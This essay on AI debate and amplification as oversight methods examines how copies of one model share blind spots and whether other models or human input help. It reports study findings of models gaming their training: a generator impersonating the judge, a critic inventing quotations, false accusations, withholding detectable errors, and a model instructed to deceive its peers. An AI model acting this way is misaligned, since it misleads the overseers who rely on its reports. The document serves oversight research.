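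Kenton and colleagues both tested and trained the copies, using the same weights in both roles. The generator reached 77.3% accuracy when trained on the correct answers. Training with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the accuracy reached by training with the judge alone. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in nearly every solution. It did not develop this habit when trained with a critic.

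The trained critic mainly pointed out steps that the generator had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a question was about real or complex numbers. In some runs, it had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whichever instructions it had. So a reward for winning can make a copy raise objections despite instructions to leave them out, though here it encouraged quibbles as well as useful criticism.

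With a weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable again.

Another test by Kenton and colleagues helps to explain why critics leave flaws unraised. They kept the generator's solutions fixed and trained the critic with access to the correct labels. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for labelling them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore learn to recognise more errors than it learned to expose by debating. A trained critic that says nothing about an error may still be able to find it, because a judge that is noisy or hard to persuade may have given it too little reward for looking.

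Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training largely overcame this instruction, and the generator reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This offers some hope that the reward for winning can override a debater's other tendencies. They describe this as a fairly mild test. It is even milder as a test of value errors, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a disposition in the weights, and because the judge's standard clearly counted wrong answers as faults.

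Neither team measured how often many copies would all miss the same error. One critic at a time reviewed each wrong solution, so a critic that missed an error might have done so by chance, and a second critic might have caught it. These experiments therefore can't show how large b is.

### Questions about values

Nearly all of these tasks have a reference answer, such as a set of tests for a program, a grid to match, or a correct sum. Researchers can therefore count errors, but only on problems where people have already agreed on what counts as an error. Errors about values often have no reference answer, because the copies may agree on something that nobody thought to put in the answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on value judgements, where a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

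The most direct evidence on groups of copies comes from the 800 questions about values in the experiments by Batra and colleagues. Of these, 280 have reference answers. One asks whether a student should submit a classmate's essay as their own when there is no realistic chance of detection. As with factual questions, communication made the copies more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, while the majority's accuracy rose by less than one point for both Qwen and Llama.

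When the copies did not communicate, shared errors were no more common on these questions than on factual ones, and for Llama they were half as common. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Claude Opus 5 also wrote 80 of the questions and their reference answers, and no independent people are known to have checked that material. If Claude had the same value error as the tested models, the copies' wrong answers would match the reference answers and be scored as correct.

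The other 520 questions have no reference answer. They include moral trade-offs, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest. For Qwen, debate made unanimity 37 percentage points more common on moral trade-offs than reflection did, and 34 points more common on questions of public policy. There was almost no increase on clear moral norms, because the copies already agreed.

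The copies' agreement could mislead a person who relies on it, even though changing one's mind about a trade-off isn't a mistake and the copies may sometimes have heard a good argument. Under reflection, the copies would often have split over whether to separate the pupils, and the person could have seen from the split that the question was open. After three rounds of debate, they would more often have given one confident recommendation.

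The form of the questions also limits what the benchmark can detect. The school question states both the benefit and the cost and offers two choices, so a copy only has to weigh what it is given. In the home-care schedule, nobody mentions continuity, so the copies have to think of it themselves. A benchmark question based on this schedule would probably say that clients with dementia will meet a stranger each day, which would remove the hardest part of the task. When all the copies give the same wrong answer to questions like these, it can therefore show that they all fail to count something as a flaw, but hardly ever that they all fail to notice it.

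*Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (2024) applies cooperative debate to value alignment, the task of giving responses that are both useful and harmless. Its debating agents outperformed single agents on several public datasets, but the usefulness and harmlessness of the outcome depended on the best responses the individual agents could give. Discussion can help a group find a good response that one of its members might have produced alone. But if no member would ever ask who is coming to wash the client, discussion can't help the group find a response that includes that question.

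Even fewer experiments have tested adversarial debate on values. Carro and colleagues had models debate moral dilemmas and measured which side was more persuasive, but not which considerations both sides left out. None of the experiments described here compared the points the copies raised with faults that came to light later, such as families' complaints about old care schedules, so the size of the copies' shared blind spot on questions of value is still unknown.

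## Whether debaters built from different models restore the guarantee

If Bob is built from a different model than Alice, he might point out a flaw that a copy of her would overlook, such as that her schedule sends strangers to clients with dementia. But different models can still make the same mistakes, because the companies that build them may train on much of the same text, use similar methods, and ask people to rate answers by similar standards.

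In the running example, copies of one model share a blind spot covering 10% of flaws, so their silence can't lower the chance of a flaw below about 2.4%. Suppose a second company's model also has a blind spot covering 10% of flaws. If the two blind spots are independent, they overlap on 1% of flaws, and the silence of many copies of both models lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.25%. If they overlap on 7% of flaws, the chance falls only to 1.7%.

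### Separately written programs that failed together

In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

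Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

One of these faults looks a lot like a blind spot. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases, and each left out the same one, even though the specification wasn't misleading.

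Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations: some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Debate training could have the same effect as testing, because it removes the flaws that some debater raises. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

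The experiment shows that engineers can't calculate the benefit of variety by assuming that versions fail independently. Variety could still be useful, since at least 19 of the 27 versions were right on each input, so a vote among all of them would never have failed.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To measure shared mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

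CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models answer ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each gets eight right. If they were independent, they would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a third of the time they would then pick the same wrong option, which adds 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore 0.653. CAPA depends on how the actual mistakes overlap:

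| Where the two models go wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong answers | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Same two questions, different wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 0.6 | −0.15 |

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. If the models give probabilities instead of single answers, the observed agreement on a question is the chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. For example, if one model gives two options 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

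An older measure, error consistency, ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so it would equal 1 whenever the models fail on the same two questions. In a debate, it matters whether the wrong answers match. If Alice and Bob give the same wrong answer, the judge hears no dispute. If they give different wrong answers, each has a reason to attack the other's answer, and the judge learns that the answer is in doubt. The judge then needs a way to rule against both, as in a format Elasky and colleagues used, where the judge separately marks each debater correct or incorrect.

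Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions. Results from the few models with an unusual architecture gave little reason to think that a new architecture alone would reverse it.

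### Different makers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of public leaderboards, found similar results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

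Different company names on two models are weak evidence that the models are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

These rates describe which answers two models give when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families, which gives some evidence of how often this happens. On one set of 1,000 items, the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average judge was wrong on about 325 items, and roughly one in six of those were items that all the others also got wrong. On 29 of the 51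 items, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Kohli estimates that differences in item difficulty explain less than 14% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges.

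In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Kish's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have error correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

In these tests, a model mostly chooses among answers that somebody else has written. Reading medical images is closer to the problem of noticing something that nobody has mentioned. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 deliberately difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed 11 of them. Overall, the systems agreed on only somewhat more verdicts than independence would predict (74.4% compared with 66.8%). Still, every system missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and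 on another image they all missed a subtle long-standing problem that changed the whole surgical plan. A debate between any two of these systems would probably have left the judge unaware of either finding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems have come to process information in similar ways.

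### Whether models also think of the same things and value the same things

A debater has to come up with its own objections, so tests with open-ended questions are more relevant than multiple-choice ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, where 1 means identical. They warn that combining models whose training overlaps may not provide true diversity.

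This result is weaker than it first looks, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

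Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% described time as a river. This was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models could produce the rarer ideas but usually didn't when they gave only one metaphor. So asking a debater for twenty objections before it picks one to argue may get more varied objections.

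A second model offers less protection against a value error if most models have similar values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of ten leading models, based on their value choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. These figures compare average scores on ten broad values, so two models could match almost perfectly and still disagree about many individual dilemmas. A group of 47 people also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models, but that doesn't show that those people all agreed about a particular question such as home care.

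*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides better evidence. It found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across model families, and suggested overlapping training text as the cause. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found differences between models when they judged 116 short moral scenarios. But among each company's models, the larger ones gave answers further from those of a representative sample of Americans.

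If models are becoming more alike while moving away from people, a second model will be least useful for catching value errors when the debaters are most capable. I say this only tentatively, because a model that differs from the average survey answer isn't necessarily wrong.

Most of the models gave more weight to care and fairness than the Americans did, which might even make them quicker to object to the strangers.

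### What happens when different models talk

Nearly all experiments with groups of different models use cooperative debate, so they can show whether a different model corrects mistakes that copies would leave uncorrected, but not whether it would beat an opponent in front of a judge.

The most striking success comes from *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), in which three copies of Llama-3.1-70B discussed hard mathematics problems. When a copy changed its answer after reading the others, 89% of the changes led to a wrong answer. Replacing one copy with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced that share to 35% and raised accuracy at the end of the discussion from 42% to 71%. The same replacement helped less in a group of GPT-4.1 copies, where the share fell from 74% to 59%.

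The improvement may not be due entirely to the newcomer being a different model. The newcomer was probably better at mathematics than Llama, and the accuracy figure seems to include its own answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a different model that was no stronger than Llama.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made a broader comparison using 23 fairly small models. When most of a group started with a wrong answer, mixed groups overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies. This is encouraging for debate, where one dissenter may be enough. But across 80 mixed groups of three, accuracy after discussion was about one percentage point lower than the accuracy of a simple vote among nine separate answers from the same models. Groups with more capable members did better, and variety added nothing further once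 the researchers controlled for ability.

Mixed groups also tend to score between the models they combine. Li and colleagues found that most of their mixed groups scored between the worst and best groups of copies. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B in four styles of discussion. The mixture always beat the average of the two models, but in one style it did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

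Discussion makes some mixed groups less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in groups of three and compared their votes before and after discussion. In the worst result, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 40% to 28% for a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. A group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions. The models often changed right answers to match the others'.

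Across three sets of questions, discussion lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons with mixed groups and in 6 of 9 with groups of copies. These proportions are almost the same, so mixing models made little difference to how often discussion lowered accuracy. The discussions did not reward models for resisting bad arguments.

Discussion can also reduce the variety a developer hoped to gain. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), groups drawn from five model families produced better but less varied creative work by debating than by voting. A developer who wants different objections should therefore collect them before the models read each other's answers.

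### Personas, prompts and steering

A second model costs money and may be hard to obtain, so developers often try to get different perspectives from one model. The easiest method is to give each copy a persona, such as a meticulous analyst. The personas tested by Ferreira and colleagues included a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they chose sets of three personas and varied how much the personas in a set differed, from nearly identical to as different as possible, based on the model's internal representations of them.

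Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on the tests where the models had room to improve. Very different personas did less harm but were still no better than having none. More varied personas didn't make the copies' first answers disagree more often, so the different instructions didn't make their answers more independent. Making the copies' word choice more or less random had no clear effect on accuracy either.

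These results may not apply to the strongest models, because personas did less harm to more capable ones. But the panels of GPT-5.5 Chat, a far more capable model, also had highly correlated errors when their members were assigned roles.

Instructions about content look more promising than instructions about character. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. So telling a model to list the people a schedule affects is more likely to help Bob than telling it to be a Zen master.

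Another approach changes the model's internal activations instead of its instructions. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, were concerned that models tend to accept whatever a question assumes. Asked which health risks of the flavouring MSG science has proven, a model may list risks even though the evidence suggests that MSG is safe. Their method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of questions that differ only in their slant, such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and "What evidence challenges the view that MSG is harmful?"
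2. Record the model's activations for both questions in each pair, subtract one from the other, and average the differences. The result is a direction, v.
3. While the model answers a new question, add α × v to its activations. A positive α pushes the answer towards one slant and a negative α towards the other.
4. Repeat this with several values of α and combine the results, giving more weight to the values that suit the question.

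Kim and Torr report that this made answers less dependent on the wording of the question and matched or outperformed debate among copies, with much less computation. It could help a debater who isn't critical enough of an opponent's schedule. If the manager asks why the nearest-carer schedule is a good idea, a steered Bob would be less likely to assume that it is.

Steering might also help with a value error. A developer could write pairs of questions that treat continuity of care as important or unimportant, and use them to steer Bob towards giving continuity more weight. But the developer would have to know that continuity is the missing consideration, and could then mention it to Bob directly. Steering Bob towards criticism in general doesn't require this knowledge, but it may make Bob criticise the overtime more harshly.

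### The cost of an unequal opponent

Unlike voting, debate requires well-matched participants. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where the result shows which player is better. The judge of a debate wants to know which answer is better, and can infer this from the result only if the debaters are about equally good.

Suppose that when two debaters are equally strong, the one with the right answer wins 75% of the time, so the winner is right 75% of the time. Now suppose Alice is stronger than Bob, so that she wins 90% of debates when she is right and 60% when she is wrong. If each debater is right half the time, the judge picks the right answer in only 65% of debates. When Alice wins, she is right 60% of the time, but when Bob wins, he is right 80% of the time. A judge who knows that Alice is stronger can be less confident when she wins, but the judge's best guess is still that the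 winner is right.

The experiment by Nilayam and colleagues suggests how much a capable liar can mislead other models. When they instructed gpt-oss-120b to defend a wrong answer, the two Llama copies in its group ended with 22% accuracy, about half of what three copies achieved on their own. The two copies were trying to reach agreement, though, and a debater rewarded for winning might have resisted better.

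An AI judge can add to the imbalance. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model 67% of the time. In a mixed debate, this bias favours whichever debater is more like the judge, whereas it favours neither if both are copies of one model.

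A developer could try to make the debate more even by giving the weaker debater more space or more time to think, and check the result on questions with known answers. Two equally strong models would not need this adjustment, but accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. So the opponents best matched to a very capable Alice may also be the most likely to share her blind spots. Prover-estimator debate has a further problem with mixed pairs, because its protection against deception relies on both debaters reasoning in similar ways.

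The value of a different but weaker Bob depends on what he replaces. In the running example, a copy raises 63% of flaws. If it wins 80% of the debates in which it raises one, it defeats about 50% of flawed answers. If a model from another company raises 70% of flaws but wins only 65% of the debates in which it does so, because Alice argues better, it defeats about 46% of flawed answers. Replacing the copy with this model would therefore make debate slightly worse overall.

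But the copy exposes none of the flaws in the shared blind spot. If the other model raises half of these flaws and again wins 65% of the time when it raises one, it exposes about a third of them. The developer does best by keeping the debate between copies and adding a second debate against the other model.

### Choosing a second model

Debate's guarantee depends partly on some debater raising the flaw. A different model can restore that part, but only for flaws that it notices and the first model doesn't. This could help most during training. If copies of Alice's model raise continuity of care once in a million debates, it will probably never come up in 100,000 debates. If Bob's model raises it once in a hundred, it will come up about 1,000 times. Alice will lose some of those debates, which gives her a reason to propose schedules with familiar carers, even if she never learns to raise the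 objection herself.

This works only if Bob argues the point well enough to win and the judge cares about it. An objection like the one about strangers meets these conditions fairly easily, because it takes one sentence to state and a person can check it by counting the names on a client's schedule. A weaker model would have a much harder time with a flaw that takes a long technical argument to explain.

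Amplification can use a second model more easily than debate can, because the models don't have to compete. The manager can ask both models which clients the schedule might serve badly, and read both lists. The advantage disappears if a copy of the first model combines the lists and drops the points it rates as unimportant.

In Young's theorem, a partner's value depends on the relevant knowledge that only it has. A developer can test for something similar, which is a better basis for choosing the second model than overall accuracy or the name of the maker. The home-care agency could show several other models the old schedules on which its own copies failed to anticipate families' complaints, then choose the model that anticipates the most complaints, even if it is less accurate on ordinary tests. If none of the other models anticipates them either, buying a second model will not solve the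 problem, and the agency will have to get the missing objections from people.

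## Whether perspectives supplied by people restore the guarantee

If no available model anticipates families' complaints, the home-care agency can ask its carers, its clients and their relatives. A carer who works with dementia patients could explain in one sentence what is wrong with the nearest-carer schedule. How much that sentence helps depends on where it enters the debate or the tree of questions, and on what the copies do with it.

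### Four ways to bring in a person's view

1. **The judge already knows it.** The person judging the debate once worked as a carer, and thinks of continuity while reading about overtime.
2. **The debate opens with it.** Somebody writes down an objection, and both debaters have to answer it.
3. **The model trains on it.** In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested training debaters partly on statements that people provide. In amplification, the questioner learns from people's subquestions anyway.
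4. **The model plays the person.** A developer tells one copy to argue as a home carer would.

The first three can bring in information the model lacks. A carer may know that a particular client lets only two people wash her, which no model could have read. A persona can't add such facts, because everything the copy says as a carer comes from the weights it shares with the other copies.

A persona could still help if the model knows about continuity but doesn't think of it when planning a schedule. But in experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, giving copies very different personas did not make their first answers disagree more often. A "home carer" persona is at least closer to the subject than a Zen master, and the agency can easily try it. If the imaginary carer has no complaints, though, the agency has learned very little about what a real one would say.

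Relying on the judge's own knowledge has a different weakness. If Alice and Bob discuss only drive times, the basic rules give the judge no turn to ask about continuity. An opening objection about continuity avoids this by making both debaters address it.

### A carer's objection, step by step

Suppose a carer reads the proposed schedule and writes, "My clients with dementia will see nineteen people a month, and some of them won't let a stranger wash them."

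If this note arrives after Alice and Bob have stated their answers, the judge has to choose between two bad schedules, because both send strangers and a debater who switches to a new answer is supposed to lose. If the note arrives before they answer, Bob can propose a schedule that gives each client with dementia four regular carers but requires longer drives. The judge can compare four carers with nineteen and will probably prefer Bob's schedule.

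In training, however, a late objection may be more useful than an early one. A debater who reads the note first only has to learn how to respond to it. If the note comes after the answers, the debater whose schedule already involves fewer carers has the advantage. This can work even if neither copy has ever taken continuity into account, because schedules differ by chance. Alice's might send seventeen carers a month and Bob's nineteen, and the judge can prefer Alice's for that reason. Training then favours whatever produced the lower number, and later debates can lower it further. If the developer adds such a note to one debate in a hundred, 100,000 debates will contain 1,000 notes. Copies that raise continuity once in a million debates would probably never raise it in those 100,000.

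The outcome is less certain if the copies share a value error. Alice may reply that clients soon get used to new faces, and Bob may agree with her and return to overtime. The judge then reads one sentence from a carer followed by two confident explanations of why it doesn't matter. The agency could let the carer reply, or reward one debater for defending the carer's objection. The second option takes less of the carer's time, but it requires a copy to argue well for a view it doesn't hold, and experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that models are less persuasive when they do this.

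In amplification, the manager can turn the note into the subquestion "How many different carers will each client see in a month?" It should ask this at the top of the tree, so that no copy can leave the number out of a summary.

H′, which later takes over the questioning, will seldom ask about continuity if carers wrote subquestions in only a few of the recorded sessions. A developer could improve on this by recording who wrote each question, training H′ to imitate each contributor separately, and always including one question from the imitation carer. The imitation carer is still a persona, but because it is built from a real carer's questions, it can contain things the original model didn't know.

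Irving and colleagues note that, for some false answers, people may be unable to find a subquestion that exposes the error. An adversarial questioner might find one, but relying on that questioner would bring back the model's blind spots.

The running example gives a rough estimate of how much seeded objections could help. When ten copies stay silent, the chance of a flaw is 2.4%, almost entirely because of the shared blind spot. If contributors raise half of the flaws in the blind spot, and the debate handles a raised objection correctly 60% of the time, that chance falls to 1.7%. If the agency makes the same effort but the contributors learned scheduling from the same records as the model, and so raise only a fifth of these flaws, the chance stays just above 2%.

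### What eight AI reviewers left out

Scientific peer review is a good source of real figures because conferences keep records of human reviewers' objections. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, collected 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed the papers. The researchers then followed the process through the authors' rebuttal, the discussion among reviewers and the final decision, and compared each stage with the human record.

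A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as those reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. All eight models' reviews combined still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

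Eight reviewers working independently would probably have missed much less than that. Kim and colleagues studied papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that a single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised. If eight reviewers each found 27% of the weaknesses independently, together they would miss only about 8%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different papers and methods, but it suggests that the models mostly found and missed the same weaknesses.

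The figure doesn't mean that a person would have found more than a model did. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer raised only 26% of the first one's points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that a GPT review covered 52% of the concerns people had raised about papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, while a human review covered 27%. Much of GPT's lead came from length, since its typical review contained 36 concerns and a person's contained 11. People are useful here because each notices different things.

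Not every point that a person raises deserves an answer. Scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues judged that only 48% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 60% of GPT-5.2's. Some of the weaknesses that the eight models missed were therefore probably not worth raising. The main omission figure also leaves out valid concerns that the models raised and no person had thought of.

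Two studies found that human reviewers raise some objections more often than models do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most models rarely criticise a paper's writing, although human reviewers regularly do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that people put more emphasis on how much computing a method needs, while models more often criticised papers for missing comparisons with other methods. One possible explanation is that bad writing and methods that need a lot of computing are a nuisance to human researchers but not to models. Carers and clients might have a similar advantage, because they have to live with the schedule.

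Human reviews also affected the final decisions. In the study described in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. All nine chose to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most chose to reject it when they read the human reviews instead.

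This difference is weaker support for adding human perspectives than it looks, because at least part of it has a simpler explanation. The conferences made their decisions after reading those same human reviews, so anyone who reads them is more likely to reach the same decision. The conferences' decisions may also have been wrong. Kim and colleagues mention two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which separate committees assessed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

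Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, discouraging conformity and highlighting weaknesses that the models had missed. None of them restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. Highlighting missed weaknesses resembles opening a debate with a human objection, so its failure is discouraging. But a panel that has to turn many strengths and weaknesses into a score may give one extra weakness little weight, while debaters can spend a whole debate on a single objection. Wei and colleagues still consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but recommend against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

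### A human audit or another model

An agency that can afford one more check could buy a fourth model or pay a person to review what the first three models passed over. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers a similar choice for a hypothetical conference looking for good papers.

Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions, and human experts find 120 of these acceptable. The number of acceptable papers among the other 800 can be estimated much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, 30 were nominated only by the first, 30 only by the second, and 6 by both. If the first two reviewers chose independently, all three missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so they found 120 of 270, or 44%. If the first two tend to miss the same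 papers, the number missed is higher and the share found is lower.

Suppose the conference can get 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the others would add at most 30 acceptable papers. If experts instead read a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, they can expect to find at least 36 acceptable ones. They can also use the sample to estimate how many remain, which they can't do by adding a fourth reviewer. But the sample uses nearly all 200 expert reviews, while adding the fourth reviewer may require far fewer.

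The same reasoning applies to flaws. If three models have flagged problems in the home-care schedules, the agency should have someone read a random sample of the schedules that none of them flagged. Of the two checks, only this one can reveal a flaw that none of the models can find, provided the person reading can recognise it.

### When one copy knows something the others do not

A developer might give an objection to one copy instead of both debaters, and hope that this copy persuades the rest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested how far one informed copy can move a group. They had three copies of one model debate cooperatively, and repeated the experiment with three different models. Some copies also read a passage about the question, and that passage could be true or false. None had instructions to deceive the others.

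On common-sense questions with two possible answers, correct information spread better than false information. A true passage given to one copy produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three copies, while a false passage given to one copy produced only 25% to 28% of the damage from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions that took several steps to answer, and one of the three models showed no difference there.

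The results were worse on moral questions. When one of three copies had read a false passage, discussion left the group 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a simple vote among copies that had read the same material but hadn't talked. This held for all three models. In a vote, the other two copies could outvote the misinformed one, but in a discussion it could persuade them.

The misinformed copies spread their answers mainly because they disagreed with the others more often and because some of them spoke last, not because they were especially persuasive. Other copies adopted the misinformed copy's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. A developer who gives a human objection to one copy should therefore vary the speaking order, because otherwise the order may affect the other copies' answers more than the objection does.

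These experiments are moderately encouraging for someone seeding a debate. One copy with good information can make a large difference, but a mistaken carer could also lead the group to a wrong answer. Becker and colleagues tested a simple precaution, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. In groups that voted, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies read a false passage, and didn't measurably lower it when the passage was true. A copy with a value error might treat the same warning as a reason to dismiss the carer, but the experiment didn't test this. The passages also pointed to a particular answer, so a copy had less to work out than it would from a carer's remark about strangers.

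### Whether people will still know things that models do not

The case for human input is weaker if models soon know everything their judges know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier research in which people seemed to oversee a language model successfully with a simple procedure. They suspect that much of the success came from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said, a strategy that has little to do with oversight.

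The judge's knowledge helps less as the model improves. Suppose the judge knows the answers to 30% of the questions. If the model is right on 60% of those, the judge's knowledge raises overall accuracy by 12 percentage points. If a better model is right on 95% of them, the gain is 1.5 points. In both cases, the judge adds nothing on the other 70% of questions.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on simple oversight procedures and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. They stress that their results cover only simple procedures and support few conclusions about scalable oversight in general. Liu and colleagues also found that the style of an argument can sway human judges.

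The argument is convincing for public facts, which a model can learn from the same books and websites as the judge. It applies less to what a carer knows about a particular client, although a model with access to the visit records might learn some of that too. Values are different because the definition of a flaw depends on what people would object to after thinking it over. A model can get better at predicting those objections, but it can't make them irrelevant.

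*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the value of human ideas. In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each agent read published research, proposed a way to train the faulty model, tried it, received a score and tried again. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with experience in AI safety.

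Thirty runs that each started from one human idea ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five different human ideas to five agents that worked together didn't help either. Runs that explored a wider range of methods didn't tend to score higher. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, yet their scores kept improving.

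So variety may help little when the agents can use a reliable score to see what works. Chen and colleagues say their comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help in general, because the agents in both sets of runs had read the same published research. The agents could also abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

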